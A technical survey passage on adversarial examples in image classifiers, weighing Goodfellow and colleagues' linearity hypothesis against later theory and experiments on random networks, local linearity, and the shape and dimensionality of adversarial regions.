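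Karpathy's post gives similar evidence. He trained a linear classifier on 1.2 million ImageNet photographs, shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels, and fooled it by adding a fraction of one category's weights to an image. A model with very weak weight decay gave the wrong category 100% confidence after practically invisible changes, while one with strong weight decay needed noticeable changes. But these classifiers chose the right category out of 1,000 only 1.6% to 3% of the time, so we can learn little from them about how an accurate model fails.

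### Training against the worst case

For logistic regression, the worst perturbation has such a simple form that one can write down the loss of a model trained on it. Replacing x with x − εy sign(w) lowers the margin y(w·x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, and the training loss, averaged over the images, becomes

ζ(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w·x + b)).

Galloway and colleagues noticed that the formula in the 2014 paper omits the label y from the sign of the gradient, so the supposed attack hurts one class and helps the other. Feng and Paudice (2026) start from the corrected form in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, where they analyze how such training behaves.

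The loss resembles weight decay with an L1 penalty:

ζ(−y(w·x + b)) + λ‖w‖₁.

Weight decay adds its penalty outside ζ, where it is the same however well the model does, while the adversarial loss puts the penalty inside ζ, where its effect depends on the image. With the same weights as before, whose L1 norm is 78.4, and ε = 0.25, the subtracted amount is 19.6. For an image with a margin of 10, increasing the norm raises the loss by almost exactly ε per unit, as much as weight decay with λ = ε. For an image with a margin of 25, the increase is less than half a percent of that. The penalty fades once the margin is comfortably larger than ε‖w‖₁, that is, once the image is comfortably further than ε from the boundary in the max norm.

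Goodfellow and colleagues concluded that L1 weight decay is more pessimistic than adversarial training because its penalty never switches off. They expected the gap to widen with more categories, since weight decay treats each category's score as if an attacker could change it independently. They tested both methods on MNIST with maxout networks, which are deep networks whose units output the largest of several weighted sums. Adversarial training worked well with ε = 0.25. An L1 penalty of only 0.0025 on the first layer left the network with more than 5% error on the training images, and networks with smaller penalties trained successfully but gained no benefit.

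They did not promise that the adversarial penalty would fade. A model that cannot fit the data well never reaches the necessary margins, and training on worst cases then makes it fit even less well. Galloway and colleagues found that this happened in the 3-versus-7 task with ε = 0.25. The penalty remained active, and for much of the training the images stayed in the range where ζ is nearly straight and the two penalties act alike. Feng and Paudice's result rules out the most severe cases by assuming that a flat boundary can still separate the classes when each training image is replaced by the box of all its permitted perturbations. Gradient descent then turns the weights toward the direction that leaves the widest gap between the boxes.

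### Sufficient, but for which models?

Goodfellow and colleagues wrote in their introduction that linear behavior in high-dimensional spaces is "sufficient to cause adversarial examples", and in their abstract they called it the primary cause of neural networks' vulnerability. The algebra supports the first claim for linear classifiers whose weights are large enough in total compared with their margins, but it cannot establish the second. Linearity is not necessary for adversarial examples, since Tanay and Griffin's classifier built on the rational numbers is far from linear but has them everywhere.

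Goodfellow and colleagues took the success of an attack that takes so little compute on deep networks as evidence for their linearity explanation. It is some evidence, but a gradient step can also raise the loss of a strongly curved function. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (2022) notes that approximate linearity would explain, at least qualitatively, why adversarial examples are so common and easy to find. However, *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that networks bend more along the FGSM direction than along random ones.

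*Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) tries to test directly whether linearity is the cause. The researchers trained MNIST networks with three hidden layers, using a different strength of weight decay for each network, and attacked them with FGSM. Weight decay clearly changed how confident the networks were in their wrong answers, but the researchers could not conclude from the accuracy figures that linearity was directly responsible for the errors. Weight decay is also a doubtful way to vary linearity, because it shrinks the weights, and a network with small weights can be just as linear as one with large weights.

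## Are deep networks linear enough for the same argument to apply?

Many tiny changes to the input can also add up to a large change in a deep network's output if the network responds almost as a linear classifier would. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed in 2014 that neural networks are "too linear to resist linear adversarial perturbation" and attributed this to how engineers build them.

### Networks built from straight pieces

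The usual nonlinear function in a deep network is max(0, y), known as the rectified linear unit, or ReLU. Its graph consists of two straight lines, and the function computed by a whole network of such units also consists of straight pieces. A tiny example with one input and two units is

f(x) = max(0, 2x + 1) − max(0, x − 3).

Below x = −0.5, both units output zero and f is flat. Between −0.5 and 3, only the first unit is active, and f rises with a slope of 2. Above 3, both are active and the slope drops to 1. The function is exactly linear within each interval and bends only where a unit switches on or off. For images, the intervals become "linear regions" in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions. If a perturbed image stays in the same region, the network's scores change exactly as a linear classifier's would.

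The graph of a maxout unit is made of straight pieces too. An LSTM (long short-term memory) network, which processes sequences such as speech or text, updates its memory at each step mainly by addition, which is linear. Older networks often used the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that levels off for large positive and negative inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that engineers carefully tune sigmoid networks to keep most units in the steeper, nearly straight middle of the curve.

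Engineers prefer linear components because they make training easier. Backpropagation multiplies together the slopes of successive layers. A unit on the flat part of its curve has a slope near zero, so the weights that feed it hardly change. Nearly linear units pass on a steadier gradient. Goodfellow and colleagues therefore saw a tension between ease of training and resistance to attack, writing that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb". They hoped that better optimization methods would one day make it possible to train more nonlinear models.

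"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" argues that deep networks do not have to be vulnerable to small perturbations. With enough hidden units, a network can approximate a function that is flat around every training image and changes only in between, which no linear classifier can do. But ordinary training does not encourage this flatness.

### One gradient step against deep networks

If deep networks are nearly linear, one step along the sign of the input gradient should fool them. The best-known demonstration used GoogLeNet, a deep network for classifying ImageNet photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues applied FGSM with ε = 0.007, which is one brightness step of an 8-bit image on GoogLeNet's scale. The network had labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence, and it labelled the altered one "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. This was a single photograph, and the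 paper gives no error rate for ImageNet as a whole.

The table shows the error rates they measured over many altered smaller images, alongside the earlier figures for shallow softmax regression. CIFAR-10 is a collection of small color photographs in ten categories, with each photograph stored as a list of 3,072 numbers.

| Model | Images | ε | Error after FGSM | Average confidence on mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
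| Shallow softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| Shallow radial basis function network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |
| Generative model (MP-DBM) | MNIST | 0.25 | 97.5% | not given |
| Ensemble of twelve maxout networks | MNIST | 0.25 | 91.1% | not given |

The CIFAR-10 value of ε is on a different scale because the researchers preprocessed the images so that pixel values had a standard deviation of about 0.5. The permitted change was about a fifth of that standard deviation.

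The deep maxout network withstood about one attack in ten, compared with one in a thousand for the linear model, but it was more confident in its wrong answers. Goodfellow and colleagues found that rotating the list of pixel values by a small angle toward the gradient also reliably produced adversarial examples. Such attacks can succeed against a curved function too, so comparing these networks with a model that does not respond linearly at all is a better test of linearity.

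### A model that is not linear, and two rival explanations

A radial basis function (RBF) network scores an image by its distance from a fixed center μ. In the simplest form, the score is exp(−β‖x − μ‖²), which is 1 at the center and falls toward zero in every direction. By contrast, a linear score keeps growing as an image moves further in the right direction, however strange the image becomes.

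A shallow RBF network misclassified 55.4% of MNIST test digits altered by FGSM, but its average confidence on those mistakes was 1.2%, compared with 60.6% on unaltered test digits. Goodfellow and colleagues called RBF networks "naturally immune" in the sense that their confidence is low when they are fooled. "Immune" is generous, since the network still got more than half the digits wrong. The paper does not give the network's error rate on unaltered digits, so it is unclear how many of the mistakes the attack caused.

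The same difference appeared on 10,000 images of pure random noise, where a model made an error if it assigned any digit a probability above 50%. The maxout network made this error on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. Softmax regression made it on 59.8%, and the RBF network on none. These images are nothing like digits, so the result is weak evidence about small perturbations, but it fits the idea that models built from linear parts grow more confident far from their training data.

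RBF networks do not generalize well because they respond only to images close to their centers. Goodfellow and colleagues tried several models with quadratic units, including deep RBF networks, and every one that was nonlinear enough to resist the attack had a high error rate on its training images. This supports the supposed tension between being easy to train and resisting the attack, though only for the training methods they tried in 2014.

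They also tested two rival explanations. One was that ordinary classifiers are fragile because they learn only to tell categories apart, whereas a generative model, which learns what the images themselves look like, would be confident only on realistic inputs. The multi-prediction deep Boltzmann machine (MP-DBM), a generative model that can also classify, misclassified 0.88% of unaltered MNIST digits but 97.5% of those altered with FGSM. The researchers conceded that some other kind of generative training might help.

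The other explanation is that each network has its own quirks, which would cancel out in an average over many networks. The researchers trained twelve maxout networks that differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights and the order of the training images, among other things. The ensemble's error rate was 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole group and 87.9% when it targeted one member. A single maxout network's was 89.4%, so averaging hardly helped. However, all twelve networks had the same design and training data, so the experiment rules out only quirks that come from randomness in training.

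### Where the linearity lies

In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples*, Luo, Boix and colleagues (2015) directly measured the linearity of three ImageNet networks, AlexNet, GoogLeNet and VGG. Objects in ImageNet can appear anywhere in the picture, while those in MNIST and CIFAR-10 are always centered and about the same size.

They first asked whether a network is linear everywhere. If it were, feeding it the perturbation alone would give a score equal to the change in score from adding the perturbation to a photograph. The two numbers were unrelated. They then tested only the neighborhood of each photograph. They drew a straight line from the score of the original image to its score after adding twice the smallest successful perturbation, and compared the line with the true scores in between. The errors were orders of magnitude smaller than in the first test. The line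 matches the true scores at both ends by construction, so this test measures only how much the scores curve between those ends, in that one direction.

Luo and colleagues tested which parts of the image mattered by applying the perturbation only inside or only outside a box that people had drawn around the object. Inside the box, it did nearly as much damage as the full perturbation. When it was applied only outside, accuracy was about 40 percentage points higher. They concluded that convolutional networks respond linearly to small changes in regions containing an object they recognize, and may respond nonlinearly elsewhere. They explained this with ReLU units, which are linear only while active. As a perturbation grows, more units output zero, and the score stops changing at its initial rate.

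This amends the 2014 hypothesis but keeps its core. FGSM requires linearity only near the image, and Luo and colleagues still attributed adversarial examples to networks acting as linear classifiers there. They also qualified the 2013 finding that every image has an adversarial example that differs from it too little to see. When they limited perturbations to those at most slightly visible, the networks still classified 10% to 20% of the images correctly.

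Luo and colleagues proposed foveation, which applies the network to a crop of the image. If the network is locally linear, its score for the crop is the score of the clean crop plus the effect of the cropped perturbation. The network has learned to recognize objects that have shifted or changed size, but a shifted or resized perturbation may lose its effect. The smallest successful perturbations cut AlexNet's top-five accuracy (how often the true category was among its top five guesses) from 78.4% to 0.5%, and cropping to the object restored it to 78.0%. Those perturbations, however, were made for the uncropped image. New ones made for the cropped image worked as well as the originals had, though a different crop again removed most of their effect.

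### Imitating another image

Sabour, Cao and colleagues (2016), in *Adversarial Manipulation of Deep Representations*, found a kind of adversarial example that the linearity hypothesis explains less well. They did not aim for a wrong label. They took a source image and an unrelated guide image, and searched for a small change to the source that would make the activity inside the network resemble that produced by the guide. If φ(I) is the list of outputs from a chosen layer for image I, the search minimizes

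‖φ(I) − φ(I_guide)‖²,

while no pixel of I may differ from the source by more than a limit δ, usually 10 of the 255 brightness steps. On Caffenet, a close relative of AlexNet, the label of the altered image matched the guide's in 95 of 100 pairs and never matched the source's.

They tested the linearity hypothesis by replacing the network with its linear approximation at the source image,

φ(I) ≈ φ(I_source) + J(I − I_source),

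where J is the matrix of slopes of every output with respect to every pixel. They searched again under the same limit and then measured how far the result was from the guide. The altered images never got closer than 80% of the original distance between source and guide. With the real network, the search cut the distance to 50% or less for layers as early as the second convolutional one. At the layer just before the category scores, the remaining distance averaged 12% with δ = 10. Sabour and colleagues concluded that linearity "may not explain" these examples.

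Their test is much harder than fooling a classifier. To change a label, a perturbation only needs to push one score above another, but to imitate the guide at this layer, it must move 4,096 outputs toward particular values. A linear approximation could be good enough for the first task but not the second.

Sabour and colleagues also compared which units were active before and after each kind of attack. Of the units active for either the original or the altered image, they calculated the share active for both. If the altered image stayed in the original's linear region, the same units would be active and the share would be 100%.

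| Layer of Caffenet | Shared active units, ordinary wrong-label attack | Shared active units, imitation attack |
|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 94% | 78% |
| Convolutional 3 | 85% | 60% |
| Convolutional 5 | 70% | 33% |
| Fully connected 7 | 39% | 12% |

Even the ordinary attack, which used the L-BFGS search of 2013, moved images well outside their linear regions. This is consistent with the nearly straight lines that Luo and colleagues found, because a score can change almost linearly while many units switch if each switch bends it only slightly and the bends partly cancel out.

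The imitation attack also worked on an untrained version of Caffenet with random weights. Sabour and colleagues took this as a sign that the network's structure might be partly responsible. Networks with random weights also appeal to theorists, who can prove things about them.

### Why one step must fool a random network

If a linear score f(x) = w·x has a weight vector that points in a random direction in d dimensions, that vector is nearly perpendicular to any given image, and the cosine of the angle between them is typically about 1/√d. The score is therefore about ‖w‖‖x‖/√d in size, and dividing by ‖w‖ gives the distance from the image to the decision boundary, about ‖x‖/√d. This is 1/28 of the image's length ‖x‖ for an MNIST digit and about 1/390 for a photograph with 150,000 inputs. Almost every image therefore has an adversarial example that is very close compared with the image's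 length.

The argument carries over to a curved function if its gradient hardly changes over the length of the step. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) makes this precise. If a step along the gradient would change the score by η were the function linear, the true change differs from η by at most |η| times the largest relative change in the gradient along the way. For example, if the score is +1 and the gradient changes by no more than 10%, a step that would lower a linear score by 1.2 leaves the true score between −0.32 and −0.08, so the label flips whatever the function's exact shape.

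The last step is to show that the gradient is stable. If the image is scaled to length √d, the input to each unit in the first layer is typically about 1 in size, and a step of length 1 changes it by only about 1/√d. Only units whose input was already very close to zero switch on or off. For an image the size of an MNIST digit, roughly one unit in a hundred switches, so the gradient barely changes. Bubeck and colleagues showed that the landscape may be very complicated over distances comparable to the image's length but is essentially linear over much shorter ones.

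A series of papers proved this kind of result under progressively weaker assumptions. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) required each layer to be much narrower than the one before and used many small gradient steps. Bubeck and colleagues needed only one gradient step, but their proof covered only networks with two layers of weights. For ReLU units, the hidden layer had to be wider than the number of inputs but could not be exponentially wide.

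Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the one-step result to any fixed number of layers. Their bound on perturbation size worsens exponentially with depth. They also proved that some limit on depth is necessary, because if the number of layers grows as a power of the number of inputs, a random ReLU network is almost constant and small perturbations cannot flip the sign of its output.

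Montanari and Wu then removed the limit on width in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*. Their proof covers a broad class of nonlinear activation functions and requires the network to be nearly linear only along the gradient, the direction in which the attack moves, rather than in all directions around an image.

### What training changes

These theorems do not cover trained networks. A random network's labels are meaningless, so its score for a digit is as likely to be positive as negative, and it is usually small compared with the gradient. Training raises the scores of the right labels and also changes the gradient, so the ratio of score to gradient could grow, which would move the boundary farther from the image. Bartlett and colleagues explicitly left open whether trained networks stay nearly linear and fail for the same reason.

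In a small experiment, Daniely and Schacham trained networks of depth 2 to 8 to tell even MNIST digits from odd ones, with every image scaled to a length of 28. Gradient descent found adversarial examples within a few units of most of the 1,000 digits tested. The theory suggests roughly this distance, but the match does not establish that near-linearity is the cause.

Other proofs cover simplified kinds of training. In *Adversarial Robustness is at Odds with Lazy Training*, Wang, Mianjy and colleagues (2022) studied lazy training, in which the weights of a very wide network barely move from their random starting values. They proved that such networks learn to classify well, but that a single gradient step on the input still fools them. In *On the (Non-)Robustness of Two-Layer Neural Networks in Different Learning Regimes*, Dohmatob and Bietti (2022) found that badly scaled starting weights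 made robustness worse in closely related lazy regimes. In both cases, training changes the random network so little that part of its weakness remains.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (2022) considers networks further from their starting weights. It identifies settings in which training a ReLU network with one hidden layer produces a fragile network, even though a robust one exists that classifies all the training data correctly. A single perturbation works on every example in the data set. But by Montanari and Wu's account, the result applies when the number of training examples is at most about √d. For images the size of MNIST digits, √d is 28, and the MNIST training set has 60,000 examples.

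*Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) reports that in ordinary networks, the number of training images whose surroundings lie in a single linear region almost always grows during training. Training seems to make the function simpler around the images, at least at the scale of the neighborhoods measured.

Cubuk, Zoph and colleagues (2017), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial Examples*, used the linear approximation to predict the smallest successful perturbation. Let Δ be the lead of the top score over a rival, and let Γ be the rate at which a step along the gradient closes that lead. If the network is linear, the label changes at

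ε = Δ / Γ.

They compared this prediction with the true value for every MNIST test digit. The two agreed closely for digits that needed only a small perturbation, and less closely for the rest. Linearity also explained why, for small ε, the accuracy lost to FGSM grew almost in proportion to ε in nearly every model they tried, from linear classifiers to large ImageNet networks. When ε was 0.2 of one brightness step, the ImageNet networks lost 10 to 25 percentage points of accuracy.

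Cubuk and colleagues nevertheless rejected linearity as the main cause. They argued that networks fail so easily because the top two scores are often almost tied, and found the same pattern in a network trained on randomly shuffled labels. The two claims are compatible, because a nearly linear response accounts for how quickly a perturbation closes the gap between the top two scores, and the size of that gap determines how soon the network makes a mistake.

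### Evidence of curvature

Attacks that take many steps offer another test. Projected gradient descent repeats small sign steps, recalculating the gradient each time and keeping the total change within ε. On a linear classifier with two categories the gradient's sign never changes, so the attack ends exactly where FGSM does. If many steps succeed where one step of the same total size fails, the function must have bent along the way. (With more than two categories, some of the advantage can also come from a change in which wrong label is the closest rival.)

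In the clearest case, which Bubeck and colleagues recount, networks trained on FGSM examples become somewhat resistant to single-step attacks but still fail against attacks with many steps. For these networks, the gradient at the image is a poor guide to what lies within the permitted distance. Results on the ordinary networks of 2013 and 2014 hint at the same thing. The L-BFGS search fooled the deep MNIST networks on every digit with an average distortion of about 0.06, while a single FGSM step with a distortion of 0.25 failed on a tenth of the digits for the maxout network. This comparison is only rough, because the networks were different and FGSM does not try to keep the distortion small.

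More recent models show the same mixture of local linearity and curvature. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (2025) studies CLIP, a widely used model that matches images with text. The paper reports that a little random noise changes CLIP's internal description of an adversarial image less than that of a clean one. In a linear model, the noise would change both equally, so CLIP's slopes must change over the short distance between a clean image and its adversarial copy.

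*Semantic Router* (2025) measures the image features of multimodal language models, which take both images and text. The researchers started from an adversarial perturbation, added an image to it at increasing step sizes, and compared the true features with a linear prediction. All the models were clearly linear for small enough steps. At a step size of 2, the prediction had an error of 0.16 and a similarity of 0.97 to the true features, where 1 is a perfect match. For larger steps the similarity fell to 0.64, so the prediction still gave the rough direction of the features but not the right values.

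A network can be made more linear around its training images and still become harder to fool, so linearity alone does not explain adversarial examples. In *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018) did the opposite of what the 2014 paper recommended. They trained ReLU networks with an extra term that enlarges the linear regions around the training images and pushes the decision boundary further away, and the networks became provably more robust. Within one linear region, the distance to the boundary follows from the formula for a linear classifier, so larger regions made it possible to calculate the exact smallest perturbation that changes the prediction for some test images. A network that is linear near its images can resist small changes if its slope is gentle compared with the top class's lead over the others. The 2014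 argument explains how an attacker exploits a steep slope, but not why ordinary training produces one.

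## Are adversarial examples isolated points or parts of broad regions?

If a network responds almost linearly near an image, its wrong answers should continue for some distance past the decision boundary. Under the pocket explanation, a longer step or a random nudge should soon restore the right label, and a perturbation made for one image should fail on most others. Researchers who tested these predictions between 2014 and 2017 found regions that were broad in some respects and extremely small in others.

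### Four meanings of "broad"

A region of wrong answers can be broad in four senses. It can extend far along a line, so that the wrong label persists as the perturbation grows. It can contain a large ball, so that an adversarial image stays adversarial when moved some distance in any direction. It can be reachable from the original image along many perpendicular directions, so that many quite different perturbations of that image work. Or it can fill a large share of the volume.

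These properties tend to go together in three dimensions, but in hundreds of dimensions a region can have some without the others. For example, the set of all MNIST images whose first pixel has a brightness between 0.500 and 0.501 extends freely along the other 783 dimensions, yet it contains no ball with a radius above 0.0005. The perturbations within 45 degrees of some fixed direction form an infinite cone, which contains balls of any size. In two dimensions this cone covers a quarter of all directions, but in 784 dimensions it covers less than one part in 10¹¹⁸.

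The answer also depends on whether one measures volume near a photograph or across the whole image space. The earlier tests on images of pure noise concern the whole space, and the experiments below look only near a photograph or digit.

Since at least a small ball of wrong answers surrounds every adversarial example, the experiments had to find out how far the regions extend.

### Following one direction

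Goodfellow and colleagues ran the first test, which varied an image along a single line. They added the FGSM pattern to a handwritten 4 at many strengths ε, both positive and negative, and plotted an ordinarily trained maxout network's scores for all ten digits, before softmax, against ε. The scores were "conspicuously piecewise linear", and the wrong labels were stable over a wide range of ε. Only images near the original got the right label. The researchers concluded that adversarial examples occupy continuous stretches of the line rather than fine pockets. By their account, a perturbation causes an error as long as it points partly along the gradient and is large enough.

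Goodfellow later published a similar plot for a photograph of a car, with the perturbation scaled from −10 to +10. The scores again followed straight lines far from the original image.

Part of this result follows from the network's architecture. A maxout network's scores along any line are piecewise linear, with finitely many bends. Past the last bend, whichever score rises fastest eventually stays highest, whatever the direction. A stable wrong label at large ε is therefore no evidence against pockets near the image, and by then the altered digit may be unreadable. The informative part of the plot is the stretch just past the boundary. If adversarial examples were scattered like the rational numbers, the label would have switched back and forth there, but it did not, at least for this one digit.

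### Adding noise to adversarial images

To test points off the line, Tabacof and Valle made adversarial images with the L-BFGS search, added random noise to them and checked whether the network still gave the wrong label.

The experiments covered three classifiers: logistic regression on MNIST, a convolutional network on MNIST, and OverFeat, which came fourth in the 2013 ImageNet competition. Each was tested with 125 adversarial images. The MNIST images came from 125 different digits, each altered toward a randomly chosen wrong label. The ImageNet images came from only 25 photographs, five from each of five categories such as "banana" and "volcano", and each photograph was altered toward five wrong labels.

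The noise was Gaussian, with a variance between 1/32 and 32 times that of the adversarial distortion, so its standard deviation was 0.18 to 5.7 times the distortion's. At each noise level, the researchers drew 100 noise patterns for each adversarial image and did the same for the unaltered originals.

Tabacof and Valle added noise to adversarial images and found that driving all of them out of the adversarial regions took noise much stronger than the distortion that had created them. They concluded that adversarial images are not isolated. However, the original images were far more stable under noise than the adversarial ones, so the regions of wrong answers were less well behaved than the regions around correctly classified images.

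Adversarial photographs withstood more noise, relative to their distortion, than adversarial digits did. When the noise had the same variance as the distortion, either all 100 noisy copies of a photograph kept the adversarial label or all of them lost it, in nearly every case. Results on MNIST were more mixed. Weak noise returned more digits to the right label for logistic regression than for the convolutional network, but strong noise left more digits misclassified for logistic regression. Tabacof and Valle also tried noise with the same distribution of pixel values as the real distortions, which had more extreme values than a Gaussian distribution. This noise changed the photographs' labels more easily than Gaussian noise did, but it made little difference for the digits.

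Random noise is an imprecise way to measure a region's shape. In d dimensions, a random pattern is nearly perpendicular to any fixed direction, so only about 1/√d of its length points back toward the original image. An adversarial photograph can therefore stay misclassified under strong noise even if the region is thin in the direction that leads back to the right label. The number of dimensions alone may explain part of the difference between photographs and digits.

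If the boundary were flat, symmetric noise would be as likely to push an adversarial image further past it as back over it, so at most about half the noisy copies should regain the right label. If all 100 copies of an adversarial photograph lost the wrong label, the region around it probably had a curved boundary or was closely bordered by other categories. Some adversarial images may therefore sit in something like a pocket, although a much larger one than the comparison with the rational numbers suggests.

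### Maps in two dimensions

David Warde-Farley and Ian Goodfellow mapped the regions in a 2016 chapter of the book *Perturbations, Optimization, and Statistics*. To make such a map, one moves an image in small steps along two perpendicular directions and colors each grid point by the label the classifier assigns there. The horizontal axis of the original maps followed the adversarial direction, according to *DeepAdversaries* (2021), a study of networks that classify galaxies. The maps resemble stained glass, and researchers call them church window plots.

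The maps add a second direction to the 2014 sweep. If adversarial examples lay along a thin line, the wrong label would disappear as soon as one moved off the horizontal axis. *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples* (Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) cites the chapter as evidence that adversarial regions are at least two-dimensional. In an October 2016 talk, Goodfellow (2016) showed maps along adversarial directions beside maps along random ones, and captioned the random ones "Adversarial examples are not noise".

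Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, drew a plane through three points: a clean image, a copy that random noise had pushed into an error, and an adversarial example found with projected gradient descent. In their main examples, one from CIFAR-10 and one from ImageNet, the two errors lay in the same connected region, whose edge looked nearly straight. The adversarial example differed from other points in the region only in being closer to the clean image. Some of their other slices were more complicated.

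A map covers only two dimensions out of hundreds or thousands, and what it shows depends on the choice of the second direction. *Controlling Over-generalization and its Effect on Adversarial Examples Generation and Detection* (2018) therefore draws four maps for each adversarial direction, each with a different random perpendicular direction. *DeepAdversaries* adds that each map has its own scale, which makes maps of different images hard to compare.

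### Counting perpendicular directions

Tramèr and colleagues studied adversarial regions by counting perturbations rather than drawing pictures. For a single image, they looked for as many mutually perpendicular perturbations as possible that each fooled the network. If an image has 40 such perturbations, one can think of its adversarial region as having at least 40 dimensions.

The method assumes that the loss is roughly linear near the image, with gradient g. A perturbation of length ε then raises the loss by about εα‖g‖, where α is the cosine of the angle between the perturbation and g. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared cosines between g and any set of perpendicular directions add up to at most 1, so at most 1/α² perpendicular directions can each have a cosine of at least α. Directions that all make the same angle with g, like the edges of a cube that meet at one end of its diagonal,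 can reach this limit.

Suppose that the network makes a mistake once its loss has risen by γ. Each direction then needs a cosine of at least γ/(ε‖g‖), a ratio that the paper prints upside down. The shortest successful step has length D = γ/‖g‖, so the count is

k = (ε/D)²,

rounded down and limited by the number of pixels. If a step of length 1 along the gradient is enough and the attacker may use a length of 5, there are 25 perpendicular directions. Doubling the permitted length quadruples the count, so the count reflects the attacker's budget as well as the network. The researchers did not know γ in advance. They tried several values and kept the one that gave the most perturbations that really fooled the network.

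On MNIST, they allowed perturbations with an L2 norm of 5, a distortion of 0.18. This is about three times the distortion that the L-BFGS search needed against the deep networks of 2013. They also tested whether each perturbation fooled a second network, and tried two other ways of finding perpendicular directions. The table gives averages per image.

| Networks (MNIST) | Method | Directions that fooled the first network | Of these, directions that fooled the second |
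|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | Approximation that includes curvature | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| Fully connected | Search inside one linear region | 2.58 | 0.45 |
| Fully connected | Directions arranged around the gradient | 44.28 | 24.87 |
| Convolutional | Directions arranged around the gradient | 15.18 | 2.24 |

The most vulnerable digits had more than 200 adversarial directions. On average, 56% of the directions transferred between the fully connected networks, which gives the paper's often repeated figure of about 25 dimensions. Only 15% transferred between the convolutional networks.

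The search found only two or three adversarial directions when it stayed inside the image's own linear region, compared with 44 when it did not. This suggests that the adversarial region stretches over many linear regions, which fits Sabour and colleagues' finding that even ordinary attacks switch many units on and off. The search still treats the loss as linear, and Tramèr and colleagues took its success as further evidence that networks behave too linearly away from their training data.

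Random perturbations of length 5 from the space that the adversarial directions span fooled the first fully connected network 99% of the time and the second 89% of the time. For the convolutional networks, the rates were 80% and 63%. The linearity explanation predicts this for mixtures that combine the directions with positive weights, because every such mixture is at least as aligned with the gradient as the individual directions are. Mixtures with weights of either sign would lower the loss as often as they raised it, so the samples were presumably positive mixtures. In that case, the adversarial examples form a solid wedge on one side of the image.

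Another measure, local intrinsic dimensionality, estimates how many dimensions a set of points fills near a given point. In a set that fills a plane, doubling the search radius finds four times as many neighbors, and in one that fills a three-dimensional space it finds eight times as many. The estimate uses the distances r₁ to r_k from an image to its k nearest neighbors:

dimension ≈ −1 / [average of log(rᵢ / r_k)].

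Earlier researchers had computed local intrinsic dimensionality from the activity inside a network and found that it separated adversarial images from normal ones. In *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, Lu, Chen and Yu (2018) showed that this separation depended heavily on the attack. On CIFAR-10, a detector using the measure caught 89% of the adversarial images made with Carlini and Wagner's attack when the images barely fooled the network. It caught 43% when the attack had to give the wrong label a clearer lead, even after being retrained on such images. The measure describes how other images are spread around a point, so it does not replace a direct count of successful directions.

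### One perturbation for many images

Goodfellow and colleagues claimed in 2014 that the direction of a perturbation matters more than the exact point it reaches, and that perturbations therefore carry over from one image to another. This follows automatically for a linear classifier with two categories, such as the one for which a single pattern turned 3s into 7s, but it has to be tested for a deep network because the gradient changes from image to image.

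In 2016, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, who had developed DeepFool, found that a single fixed perturbation could fool a deep network on a large share of the images they added it to. They called such perturbations universal adversarial perturbations. Dohmatob, Guo and Goibert (2022), in *Origins of Low-dimensional Adversarial Perturbations*, report that these often transfer better across data sets and networks than ordinary perturbations.

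Dohmatob and colleagues also explain when a shared direction works. An attacker restricted to certain directions can use only the part of the gradient that lies along them. If a single direction captures a quarter of the gradient's length at some image, the perturbation has to be about four times as long as the best one for that image. A universal perturbation is therefore possible if the gradients at different images have a large component in common. One can find that component by collecting gradients from many images and extracting the few directions that account for most of them. (Their definition lets the attacker shorten or reverse the perturbation for each image, which is somewhat easier than adding one fixed pattern to all of them.)

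Even directions chosen without regard to the gradient can produce adversarial examples if there are enough of them. A random set of k directions in d dimensions captures about √(k/d) of any gradient's length. Dohmatob and colleagues cite an attack called SimBA that changes as few as 1,665 randomly chosen values out of about 150,000 in an ImageNet photograph and succeeds more than 98.6% of the time. The formula gives about a tenth of the gradient's length for that many directions.

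They also prove that if the region with a given label is bounded and images are spread evenly through it, almost any single direction is adversarial, and the perturbation can be about √d times shorter than the images. This happens because nearly all the volume of a high-dimensional ball lies close to its surface. Real digits cannot be spread this way, because short random shifts would then cause widespread errors, but the deep MNIST networks of 2013 made no errors on training digits with added noise of standard deviation 0.1, which has a length of about 2.8.

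Location still matters to some extent. Some images lie much further from the boundary than others, and a universal perturbation has to be longer than one tailored to a single image. The pocket explanation predicted a much stronger dependence on location, in which a perturbation would rarely work on any image except the one it was made for.

### How little of the neighborhood they fill

The experiments rule out isolated points and pockets so small that a slight nudge leads out of them. They do not contradict the 2013 description's other claim, that one almost never reaches adversarial examples by chance. If 44 perpendicular directions are evenly arranged around a gradient, each has a cosine of 1/√44, or about 0.15, with it. A random direction in 784 dimensions reaches that cosine only about once in 80,000 tries. An image can thus have dozens of independent adversarial directions and still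 be safe from nearly all random changes of the same length.

Ford and colleagues measured the share of noisy copies that received a particular wrong label for their two main examples. They added noise with a standard deviation of 0.04 to a CIFAR-10 image, and the network labelled 0.21% of the noisy copies "frog". With noise of 0.08 on an ImageNet photograph of a panda, 0.1% of the copies were labelled "miniature poodle". Each figure covers only one wrong label at a noise strength the researchers chose, but both are clearly above zero.

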